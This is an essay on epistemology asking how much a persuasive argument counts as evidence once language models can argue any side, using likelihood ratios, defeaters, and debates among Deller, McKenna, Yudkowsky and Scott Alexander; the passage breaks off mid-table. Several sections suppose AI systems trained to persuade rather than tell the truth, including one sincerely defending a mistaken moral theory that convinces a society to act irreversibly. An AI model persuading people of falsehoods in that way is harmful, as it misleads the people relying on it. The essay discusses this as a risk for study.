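# What a strong argument is worth as evidence when AI can argue for any conclusion

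## How an argument counts as evidence

People rely on arguments because they cannot look into every question themselves. An argument gives reasons, called premises, for a further claim, called the conclusion. A listener who finds the reasons convincing usually becomes more confident in the conclusion. This made some sense when a convincing case for a false claim took skill and work to build, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write one in seconds for whichever side a user names. How much a convincing argument should still count as evidence is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

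Suppose a reader finds an essay in favour of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. The essay is clear, well sourced and fair to opponents, and the reader becomes somewhat more confident in its conclusion. The reader then learns that a language model wrote the essay, and that a minute later it wrote an equally good one against the law because someone asked for it. The first essay is as accurate as it was before, but most people would feel some pressure to give up part of the confidence they had gained. It is less obvious than it seems how much they should give up, or why.

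Developers aim for roughly this result. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests them with paired prompts, and eWeek, in *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, gives a pair on this very law: one prompt asks for the case that it strengthens healthcare, the other for the case that it weakens it. Other language models grade the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude, as grader, marked a pair down when one answer was notably more persuasive or clearer than its twin. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In an earlier round that Fortune (2025) reported, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The aim is reasonable, since a chatbot that argued better for one party would be a partisan.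 But the better a model does on such a test, the less a reader can infer from the quality of its essay about which side is right. (The graders are models, so the scores do not establish that human readers would find the two essays equally convincing.)

### Soundness, strength and force

The trouble with the two essays starts with the ambiguity of "good argument." A deductive argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid, but it gives no reason to believe its conclusion because its premises are false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is always true. Many bad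 arguments also have true conclusions, so finding a flaw in an argument doesn't refute its conclusion. Arguments about policy are rarely deductive. Their premises make a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it, so they can be sound only in the looser sense that their premises are true and support the conclusion.

The strength of an argument is how convincing it seems to a listener who has given it ordinary attention, so it depends on the audience, while soundness does not depend on whether anyone can recognize it. An argument can easily have one without the other. For example, a correct proof can look like gibberish to an outsider, and a fluent essay can convince readers even though it rests on an invented statistic.

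An argument's evidential force is how much hearing it should change a particular listener's confidence in its conclusion. This varies between listeners, and someone who heard the argument yesterday should hardly change their confidence at all on hearing it again today. Psychologists sometimes use "strength" for something close to this. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) sets out a theory in which textbook fallacies, such as arguing from ignorance, can be strong or weak depending on their content. For example, "Nobody has found a side effect, so the drug is safe" is a poor argument if nobody has looked, but a decent one after twenty large trials.

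### Why anyone learns from an argument

It is a little odd that an argument can teach people something without giving them any new facts about the world. Most people do not know whether 8,051 is prime, though the answer follows from arithmetic they have accepted since childhood. If someone tells them that 83 times 97 is 8,051, they can check the multiplication and learn that the number is not prime.

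The standard theory of rational belief, Bayesianism, cannot account for learning from argument alone. It treats beliefs as degrees of confidence that obey the laws of probability and change as new information comes in. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, trace the difficulty to two consequences of those laws. A rational agent must be certain of every logical truth, and must never be less confident of a claim than of anything that entails it, however hard the entailment is to see. Such an agent already knows all the logic there is, and "you cannot learn what you already know". It could learn from new facts that an argument reported, but it would learn nothing about the conclusion from a pure argument, one that only draws out what the listener's own evidence implies.

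People are not like that, and philosophers disagree about how to describe them. Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that an agent could be unsure whether A entails B and then update on finding out, much as a physicist might discover that a theory predicts some known result. Skipper and Bjerring object that Garber's agent must still be certain of every truth that follows by simple logic within its own restricted vocabulary, and some of those truths are extremely complicated. They prefer to model which inferences an agent can actually carry out with its mental resources. Dogramaci, in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, goes further and denies that even an ideally rational person would have to know all of logic. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, approach the puzzle through computation. The usual view is that the premises of a deduction already contain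 its conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of standard logic, whether it is a logical truth.

On any of these accounts, an argument saves its listener work, but a listener who needs that help often can't check whether the arguer did the work properly. Checking takes a minute for the argument about 8,051, but it might take months for a case for or against a health insurance law. So people go by how convincing the argument seems, and treat its strength as a sign that it is sound. How reliable that sign is depends on how often false claims have strong arguments behind them.

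### Putting numbers on it

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, a listener multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation is not evidence for or against the claim.

Suppose a strong argument for the claim turns up with probability 0.6 when the claim is true and only 0.2 when it is false, because good cases for false claims are hard to build. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so finding a strong argument triples the listener's odds. A listener who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 3 to 1, which is 75%. A listener who began at 10% moves to 25%.

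Now suppose good arguments become easy to produce, and the probabilities rise to 0.95 for true claims and 0.90 for false ones. The ratio drops to about 1.06, so the listener who began at 50% ends at about 51%.

| | Strong arguments are costly | Strong arguments are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a strong argument if the claim is true | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability of a strong argument if it is false | 0.20 | 0.90 |
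| Likelihood ratio of finding one | 3 | 1.06 |
| Confidence after finding one, starting from 50% | 75% | 51% |
| Likelihood ratio of finding none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confidence after finding none, starting from 50% | 33% | 33% |
| How often a search finds none, if half of claims are true | 60% | 7.5% |

Strong arguments become weaker evidence as they become available for more false claims. Once nine in ten false claims have a strong argument, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.11, even if every true claim has one, so better arguments for true claims can do little to raise it.

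Failing to find a strong argument has a ratio of 0.5 in both columns of the table (0.4 over 0.8, then 0.05 over 0.10), so it remains moderately good evidence that the claim is false, even when a capable model has done the searching. Faint praise can work in a similar way. A paper Hahn co-wrote on being "damned by faint praise" uses a version of Bayes' theorem to predict when weak good news about someone will lower people's opinion of them, and the predictions fit the experimental data well. A reader who hears only that James is punctual and polite may conclude that there was nothing better to report. But when strong arguments are easy to produce, failures become rare, falling from 60% of searches to 7.5%. Counting both finds and failures, a search for a strong argument now moves the listener by 2.5 percentage points on average, down from 20.

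These probabilities are illustrative, and experiments would have to show whether the figure for false claims really rises almost as high as the figure for true ones. An older dispute about hired advocates concerns the ratio between these two figures. In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality, imagined a clever arguer hired by whichever box owner pays more to claim that the owner's box holds a diamond. The arguer writes the conclusion first and looks for reasons afterwards, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more, which means a ratio of 1. A pseudonymous blogger, dkl9 (2023), replied in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing argument is hard to make, and that for many false claims an arguer "with ordinary resources" cannot make one. If so, the ratio stays above 1 even for a paid advocate. The reply is right for arguers with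 ordinary resources, but language models have changed the resources arguers have.

### A market where this happened

Job applications are one measured case of writing that lost its value as evidence. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, an action tells employers something about a worker if it is easier for better workers to do. A carefully tailored application used to work this way. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

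Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that wrote tailored cover letters at a click. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by an employer fell by 52%. The tool wrote only about 17% of letters, but the correlation weakened for the others too. Employers could not tell which letters came from the tool, so workers who had written their own benefited less from tailoring them.

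A cover letter is a sign of a worker's ability, much as an argument is supposed to be a sign of a claim's truth. The parallel holds only to the extent that good arguments used to be easier to make for true claims than for false ones. The harm to the market is also uncertain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications carry no information, and found that employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often. Cui and colleagues used data from the months after the tool arrived and found no change in total hiring or in job completion, though they call this result preliminary.

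### What the second essay does to the first

The reader of the two essays has run into what philosophers call a defeater, something that takes away or weakens the justification for a belief. John Pollock sorted defeaters into rebutting and undercutting ones, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives a standard example of each. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false, as when Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the belief, as when a visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on the assembly line and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The widgets may well be red, but looking red is no longer a reason to think so, because they would look red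 under those lamps anyway. In the terms of the table, the lamps push the probability of the observation, given that the belief is false, toward 1. McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* counts even a reduction in support as defeat.

An equally good essay on the other side can either rebut the first essay or undercut it, depending on how hard such essays are to produce. Assume that the figures in the table hold for arguments against the law with the sides swapped, and that the two essays turn up independently. When strong arguments are hard to produce, both appear together only 12% of the time. The second essay is then evidence for the other side, a rebutting defeater, and it cancels the first exactly because their likelihood ratios, 3 and one third, multiply to 1. When strong arguments are easy to produce, both appear together about 86% of the time, and the second essay is hardly any evidence for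 the other side. It is instead an undercutting defeater, because it reveals that strong essays are easy to produce and that the first one was therefore weak evidence.

The reader ends at 50% both times, but the rebuttal affects only the reader's view on health insurance. Discovering that a strong essay was available for either side also casts doubt on every other essay of that sort the reader has admired, on any subject. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, calls the general condition "pervasive undercutting defeat" and argues that it would weaken our warrant for beliefs we form through argument. The warning is about AI that is far more persuasive than people and not reliably truthful, and the paper gives reasons to expect both.

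### That it exists, and what is in it

The calculation so far has considered only whether a strong argument was produced. That fact loses its value as evidence when anybody can produce a strong argument for any conclusion. But an argument also gives the listener facts and steps of reasoning, and these may keep their value. For example, a listener who is told that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97 can check this by multiplying, and then doesn't need to consider whether the claim came from a liar, a paid advocate or a language model.

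The facts in an argument are less safe to rely on than its steps, because the arguer chooses which facts to mention. In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky has the clever arguer say only true things but lets him leave some out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is in fact more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A buyer who can't examine the box and count all the signs has to allow for the ones the arguer left out.

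The allowance a listener should make for selection can be large. Suppose ten studies bear on a claim, and each comes out in favour with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Three studies picked at random are about 3.4 times as likely to all be favourable if the claim is true as if it is false, so seeing three favourable results should take a listener from 50% to 77%. Now suppose an advocate quotes three favourable studies whenever at least three exist. That happens 99% of the time if the claim is true and 83% of the time if it is false, so the ratio is only about 1.2 and the listener should move only to 54%, even though the studies are real and the advocate reports them accurately. Reading the other seven studies would recover the lost information, but many listeners have no way to check them.

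Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI shifted attitudes 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did in text conversations. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it was as persuasive as debaters who had had extra coaching.

*Who is arguing for?*, published in The Argument, quotes the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, who wrote that seeing a model make a cogent-sounding case for virtually any position had left him "cynical about human debate and discourse". The most pessimistic of five current answers partly agrees with him, holding that argument strength stops being evidence and that a prudent listener should barely move on hearing a good case. Defenders of argument reply that people should still judge an argument on its merits, whoever or whatever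 wrote it. A third answer is to put more trust in sources, based on their track records and on provenance, the record of who or what produced a text and how it changed. A fourth, more demanding answer is to replace persuasion, wherever the subject allows, with predictions, bets and proofs, which are much harder to supply for a false claim. The fifth is to use AI critics. If they can expose the flaws in bad arguments as easily as other systems write them, fewer false claims will keep a strong case, and the 0.90 in the table will come back down.

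## The view that argument strength stops being evidence

Ari Deller, a doctoral candidate in philosophy at Cambridge, makes the fullest case for this view in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*. Deller expects language models to become far better at persuading people than at telling them the truth, even if no AI company wants that. Developers can only train a system towards what somebody can measure. People can tell when an answer has persuaded them, but they often can't tell whether it is true, and judging its truth gets harder as the questions go further beyond what they know.

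A system trained this way would write persuasive arguments for any conclusion. Many would be what Deller calls infelicitous, meaning that the conclusion is false or the argument gives no good reason to believe it. As these arguments spread, they would become a large part of what people base their beliefs on, and persuasiveness would stop indicating that an argument is good. In Deller's view, someone who believed a claim because of a persuasive argument would then not know it, even if the claim were true.

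*Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (McKenna 2026), a commentary on the paper, discusses Deller's comparison with diamonds. Jewellers used to pick out fakes by testing how well a stone conducts heat. This worked until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which passes the test. Suppose a dealer has 500 diamonds mixed up with 500 fakes. If 10 of the fakes are moissanite and the others fail, 510 stones pass and 98% of them are diamonds. If 450 are moissanite, 950 stones pass and only 53% are diamonds, so the test is barely better than picking stones at random.

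Like the red lamps in the factory, the moissanite is an undercutting defeater. Passing the test is no longer much of a reason to think a stone is real, but a stone that passes is no more likely to be fake than an untested one. Similarly, a reader who sees a chatbot make a convincing case for a tax should go back to whatever their other evidence supports, rather than conclude that the tax is a bad idea.

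Deller predicts that persuasive arguments for false conclusions will be common, which could turn out to be wrong. This differs from the old sceptical point that any belief might be wrong. Persuasive arguments for false conclusions have always been possible, but that possibility alone was little cause for concern, just as one moissanite stone in a laboratory would not have troubled any jeweller.

### Power or quantity

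McKenna accepts that AI threatens beliefs formed through argument but prefers not to base this on a prediction of super-persuasive machines. Persuasion depends on the audience as well as the speaker, and there may be a limit to how persuasive anyone can be. McKenna focuses instead on language models' ability to write arguments on all sides of any question at almost no cost. The models only need to be about as persuasive as good human writers, which they already are. Many of the conclusions contradict each other, so many of the arguments must be bad, and nobody has time to examine more than a few.

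This version is easier to defend, but McKenna points out that intellectuals also argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, so a fairly large share of their arguments must be bad too. If that were enough for a defeater, nobody could learn anything from a philosopher. McKenna thinks Deller's best reply is that people produce few persuasive arguments because producing them is slow and difficult.

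Scarcity can't be the whole answer. If people write ten arguments for each of five incompatible positions, at least 80% of the arguments have a false conclusion. That is still true if language models then write ten million for each position. The dealer's trouble likewise came from the share of fakes that passed the test, so a larger shipment with the same mix would have been no worse. But when arguments are easy to produce, positions that nobody would have spent a month defending get a strong case, and each argument gets less scrutiny. The first effect makes a false claim more likely to have a strong argument, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

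Another objection is that people are not so easily fooled. Some psychologists hold that humans evolved "epistemic vigilance", a capacity for guarding against bad information from others. Deller replies that if vigilant people still find AI arguments persuasive, the original problem remains. If they are so vigilant that they reject all of these arguments, including the good ones, they still can't learn from argument. McKenna adds that vigilance could also be overwhelmed, since it did not evolve to cope with so many arguments.

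### Explaining an argument away

A commenter on an early internet forum about rationality reached a similar conclusion by imagining an AI that argues brilliantly for Zoroastrianism. The commenter compared the AI to a friend who says he has seen a UFO. The friend's report should make a listener somewhat more confident that UFOs exist and that the friend tells lies. But if the listener already knows that the friend lies all the time, the lying fully explains the report, which then gives no reason to believe in UFOs. In the same way, if the listener knows that the AI can make a great case for anything, that ability explains its great case for Zoroastrianism.

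This is also a matter of degree. Suppose an ordinary arguer finds strong arguments at the rates the earlier table gives for when they are hard to find (0.6 and 0.2), while a genius always finds one. The listener starts at 50% on the claim and isn't sure whether the arguer is ordinary or a genius.

| Chance beforehand that the arguer is a genius | Likelihood ratio of a strong argument | Confidence in the claim afterwards | Chance afterwards that the arguer is a genius |
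|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 75% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 57% | 71% |
| 90% | 1.04 | 51% | 96% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 100% |

In the middle rows, the argument raises both probabilities, as the UFO report did. The more a listener suspects that the arguer could have argued for anything, the more the listener's update is about the arguer's skill rather than the claim.

The person the commenter was answering objected that the truth should still make some difference, because even a very intelligent AI would find it easier to argue for a true claim. dkl9 made the same point about Yudkowsky's clever arguer, and the ratio will surely seldom be exactly 1. But conceding this barely weakens the view. With the earlier figures for arguments that take little effort to produce (0.95 and 0.90), a listener would need about twenty independent strong arguments to shift their belief as much as one used to. Twenty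 arguments from the same model would not be independent, since a model that can write one strong case for a false claim can probably write nineteen more.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

The blogger Scott Alexander defended a policy of not letting arguments persuade him on certain subjects in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), long before chatbots could argue well. Learned helplessness is psychologists' term for giving up after repeated efforts make no difference. A friend had complained to Alexander that few people have the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once someone has proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this skill would be a disaster for most people.

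His example was ancient history. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a pseudohistorian who thought Venus had been a comet, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Every theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true.

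This test is clever because it let him estimate how often he was fooled without knowing any ancient history. If four books with incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least three of them are wrong, so the books that convinced him were right at most one time in four. Anyone can now run the test in an afternoon by asking a language model to make the best case for each of several incompatible answers and counting how many seem right.

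If someone gives Alexander a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians believe, he will nod, say that it makes complete sense, and refuse to change his mind. He calls this the correct Bayesian action because, if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they are and stick with his prior, the confidence he had beforehand. He overstates this slightly by also refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the arguer is right, since someone who gave a theory a 2% chance before hearing the argument should still give it 2% afterwards.

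He doesn't recommend the policy to everyone or for everything. In his 2019 repost of the essay, he says he trusts his own reason in most cases, except on infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time, because it would let politicians, crooked businessmen and charming partners talk them into anything. He approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated and pooled them, because so many medical studies are wrong. He is still glad that a few people never become helpless. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

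These exemptions depend on how good the arguer is. Experts treat being persuaded as decent evidence in their own fields, because their judgment is good enough that bad arguments mostly fail to persuade them. If an AI could convince experts of falsehoods about their own subject, they would be where Alexander was with the Bronze Age, and they would have reason to change their minds as rarely as he does. Research would slow down, since much of it depends on experts taking odd new ideas seriously. (Someone might reply that an AI this capable would be the better expert anyway, but that only helps people who have some reason to trust it other than its arguments.)

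Some commenters on Alexander's essay thought he had given up too early. One, celandine13, said judging strange claims isn't that hard. She would look at Wikipedia and one scholarly paper, and if she was still unsure and interested, she would read several more and ask experts she knew. Even outside her field, she could tell a study with 15 subjects from one with 15,000. Another commenter answered that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and thought global warming was a hoax.

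In Chris Hallquist's experience, anyone who follows the dispute between evolution and creationism for long enough eventually sees who is right. Alexander replied that this dispute is unusual because evolution is so well established and because experts have rebutted creationists point by point. Historians rarely do that for pseudohistorians. This seems to be his best answer, and it implies that he feels helpless partly because good rebuttals are scarce. If AI critics could supply them for every subject, he would have less reason to feel helpless.

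### A policy for keeping the beliefs one has

The most serious objection to this view is that it favours whatever a person already believes. If someone gives a true claim only a 10% chance, four independent strong arguments raise that to 90% when each has a likelihood ratio of 3, but only to 12% when each has a ratio of 1.06. A listener who rightly discounts strong arguments therefore stays close to the beliefs they got from upbringing and luck. Under Alexander's policy, someone who believes in astrology would keep believing in it, and he partly admits the problem when he notes that in some circles the belief that astrology doesn't work is the one that sounds weird.

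The commenter komponisto argued that ordinary people are already far too stubborn, and would gladly have accepted more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander answered that making people less resistant to arguments would produce many new homeopaths and terrorists for each person who ended up thinking better. Neither offered data, and the answer must depend on which arguments people are likely to meet. An increase in easily produced arguments for false claims would strengthen Alexander's case.

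The 2013 essay, however, contains a passage, missing from the repost, about *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book that made a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong. He called it "terrifying" because he had no good standard for deciding whether to dismiss its author as another Velikovsky. To a reader, a correct attack on a mistaken consensus can look just like a crank's attack on a sound one, and the policy would block both.

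Defenders can say that people may still change their minds for reasons other than arguments. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists were unconvinced until measurements of the sea floor settled the matter in the 1960s. Someone who ignored Wegener's arguments but accepted the measurements would still have reached the right answer, though fifty years late. Alexander was less optimistic. When a commenter suggested testing ideas against reality, he replied that people can usually choose which of several conflicting studies to believe, and that cranks do the least damage on questions anyone can easily test.

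In practice, people may also apply the policy selectively. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that persuasive systems could intensify motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards what they want to believe. Someone can ask a chatbot for a good argument for a welcome conclusion, then dismiss an argument for an unwelcome one because "you can get an AI to argue for anything". Consistency requires discounting both, and a reader who discounts only opponents' arguments becomes more confident without having learned anything.

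The view also casts doubt on the argument for it. That argument is rather persuasive, but a chatbot could write an excellent version of it and an excellent reply. If persuasive arguments give people no reason to believe their conclusions, this one gives them no reason to accept the view.

The best answer to the charge of contradiction is to limit the claim to arguments that the listener can't check. In Alexander's reasoning about the Flood, four books convinced him and at most one of them can be right, so at least three of the convincing books were wrong. Readers can check that inference without trusting his eloquence. Experiments can address the further question of whether strong arguments for false claims are common. Limiting the claim removes the contradiction but gives up some of the view, because checkable arguments keep their force. How much the view still covers depends largely on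 how many of the arguments people care about are checkable.

### Arguments on demand

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the risks of AI, predicted systems that would take any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and return the most convincing arguments for it. Any chatbot user can now do roughly this. Dai also expected that people would then be unable to join any discussion, online or offline, without the risk that someone would hijack their values. That prediction assumes much more about how far people can be pushed.

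Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, opened *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, with Dai's prediction and a question from a writer called Benquo. Benquo asked whether most people already live in such a world, where taking arguments at face value is a "security vulnerability". He suggested that such people would dismiss fancy arguments and judge whether the speaker seemed friendly by signs of group membership that are hard to fake. Kokotajlo thought there was a case that this has been true to some extent for millennia, and that better persuasion tools would make it more so.

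If Benquo is right, people who stop listening to arguments follow their group rather than simply keeping their old opinions, so they share its mistakes. Alexander himself deferred to professors of archaeology, which worked because he had picked a good group to follow.

Kokotajlo's forecast was milder than the quotations he chose. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, leaving society somewhat but not massively worse at reasoning together. But he gave a 5% chance that this was a more important problem than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

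Kokotajlo also considered whether the correct side of a debate might win more often if every side had equally powerful software for making arguments. He thought this possible but unlikely, because two decades of widespread internet use and big data didn't seem to have had that effect. This is weak evidence, because the sides didn't have equal tools during those decades. Kokotajlo himself expected the larger ideologies, with their money and data, to have better software than the others.

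### Moral questions nobody can check

The undercutting argument applies even when no one is dishonestly using AI to argue for whatever suits them. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises the possibility that the bigger risks lie in a world where developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, but people are not "philosophically competent" enough to handle persuasive systems safely.

Suppose a developer with good intentions wants a model to become better at moral philosophy. The obvious method is to have the model write arguments and pay professional philosophers to grade them. This rewards arguments that convince philosophers, whether or not they are correct. In mathematics, a proof checker would catch a convincing but invalid proof, but no such checker exists for arguments about how much people owe to future generations. The model could then sincerely offer a mistaken moral theory, defend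 it better than anyone can attack it, and convince a society to do something irreversible. Every expert who examined the theory might agree with it, but their agreement would be poor evidence that it was true.

One possible remedy is to penalize a model in training whenever it convinces its judges of something provably wrong, in the hope that it becomes worse at persuading people of falsehoods in general. It is unclear whether the effect would carry over to questions without proofs, which are the ones that matter here. Some people would go further and pause AI development until philosophers have worked out what makes philosophical reasoning correct. But many people would probably judge any such account by whether it agreed with their existing moral beliefs.

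In ethics, refusing to listen to arguments is no safer than listening. Geologists could wait for measurements, but no measurement could have shown that slavery was wrong. Its opponents had to argue with people who had grown up thinking it normal, and a listener with Alexander's policy would have found their conclusion weird and kept the old view. The undercutting argument therefore applies most strongly in ethics, because nobody can check the answers, but following it there also does the most harm.

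### What would have to be true

For the view to be right, AI would have to argue almost as persuasively for false claims as for true ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI can argue for false claims, but that alone isn't enough to support the view. If strong arguments were available for 95% of true claims but only 50% of false ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1.9, and finding a strong argument should still raise a listener's confidence in a claim from 50% to 66%.

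For this view to hold, people would also have to encounter many easily made arguments. Suppose the figures for easily made arguments apply to one in ten of the claims a reader comes across, the figures for hard-to-make arguments apply to the rest, and the reader can't tell which is which. A strong argument then still raises the reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 70%. If the figures for easily made arguments apply to nine claims in ten, it raises confidence only to 52%. Exposure could grow even if people don't seek out debates. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes how people who come to treat chatbots as assistants, colleagues or even romantic partners might start to trust and defer to them.

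## The view that arguments should still be judged on their content

Even the pessimists accept that checkable arguments, such as the one about 8,051, are equally strong whoever makes them. Defenders of argument think the same is true in less exact subjects. If a tax would cost more to collect than it would bring in, that is a reason not to have it, and the reason is just as good when a paid lobbyist gives it.

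Someone who dismisses everything a language model writes will also dismiss its good arguments, including any that no person has thought of. The policy is also hard to apply, because anyone can publish a chatbot's argument under their own name. Arguments can also help people understand why a claim is true, which trusting a source can't do. A driver who knows that a bridge has a weight limit because of its beams can see that the limit may change once the council replaces them, without waiting for an announcement.

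Logic textbooks usually list the ad hominem, which attacks the arguer rather than the argument, as a fallacy. Christopher Johnson questioned this in 2009, arguing that people's ability to reason is limited. His opponent had advised people to look into the topic themselves, but Johnson replied that there will always be times when they can't (quoted in Jason 2011). Much of the disagreement about AI arguments is over how often people can't look into a topic themselves.

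### Whether it is irrational to be moved by AI

In *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna imagines a chatbot that gives many good arguments for lower taxes, especially on the very rich. Someone talks to it, thinks the arguments over, and becomes substantially less confident that the rich should pay more. McKenna sees nothing irrational in this, whatever the truth about taxes, because the person has responded to new evidence.

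McKenna concedes that people can seldom assess a whole argument for themselves. They can do so when it rests only on logic or the meanings of words, or when they already know the relevant facts. But when an argument for a tax cut cites data on growth, most listeners have to decide whether they trust the arguer to report the data accurately and fairly. McKenna replies that this problem is not special to AI. Chatbots invent facts and pick up biases in training, but people also lie, make mistakes and obscure things. Unless AI is typically much less reliable than people, McKenna concludes, its arguments deserve about as much trust as theirs.

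A more cautious critic might say only that learning from a chatbot is less rational than the alternatives, but McKenna asks what those alternatives are. Few people can work out most issues alone. A well-informed, trustworthy friend would be a better guide to the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya than a chatbot's summary, but an ill-informed friend would be worse, and most people don't have an expert friend for every subject.

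This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts machines as such. It is less good as a reply to the problem of the two essays, since McKenna sets aside bad actors and imagines companies whose chatbots argue for conclusions the companies themselves endorse. A chatbot that argues for whichever side the user names could be more accurate than any newspaper and still mislead, like the advocate who truthfully quoted three favourable studies out of ten. It may be rational to update on its argument, but the right update could be tiny. (McKenna's own main worry is that a few companies could come to dominate the supply of arguments.)

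People seem to be more critical of arguments when they know or suspect that AI was involved. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found this when it tested a language model in debates. On the content view, this is an improvement if it leads people to check more of the premises, but a prejudice if they only judge the same premises less likely to be true.

### Argument and authority

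Yudkowsky, who came up with the clever arguer and the diamond, made a more exact case for content in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener called Arthur gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. Both then present full, equally good technical cases, and Arthur confirms the references. The geologist now has only a slight advantage. Knowing the speakers' credentials doesn't make their arguments irrelevant in the same way. If one speaker explains a claim in detail and another makes several leaps of faith, the first claim stays far more plausible even if Arthur learns that their credentials are equal.

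Yudkowsky explains this by the order of causes. When a claim is true there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have come across those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign. He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night makes no difference. In the language of probability, the sprinkler "screens off" the night, and the argument screens off the expert:

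P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky adds the condition that Arthur must know enough to understand the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". Even then, an expert's authority still counts for a little, because a good expert is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side and because some steps require judgment that takes decades to develop. Yudkowsky would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself on the same statement about probability. But he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

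A hired arguer makes an argument because of the fee, whether or not the claim is true. This doesn't matter to someone who has checked a deductive argument. But a policy argument can have true premises and still leave out a fact that outweighs them, so a listener who has confirmed every premise can still learn something from knowing who paid for the argument.

### Three readers of one report

Defenders and critics of the content view often fail to address each other's claims because the defenders are discussing an argument's soundness, which is the same for every reader, while the critics are discussing its evidential force, which depends on what a reader can check.

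Suppose a haulage company wants to send heavier lorries over an old bridge, and has a chatbot write a report arguing that the bridge can take them. A structural engineer checks all twenty steps of the argument. A maths teacher checks the twelve that involve arithmetic or published traffic counts, but can't judge the other eight, which are about metal fatigue. A shopkeeper reads the report with ordinary care and notices nothing wrong.

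Assume that each reader starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound, that an unsound version has exactly one bad step, and that nobody objects to a good step. The engineer would miss a bad step 1% of the time. The teacher would catch any error in the twelve steps and none in the other eight. The shopkeeper would catch one error in twenty, and only if it was in an easy step.

| Reader who finds no flaw | Chance of missing a flaw placed at random | Confidence that the argument is sound | Confidence if the arguer chose where to put any flaw |
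|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Teacher | 40% | 71% | 50% |
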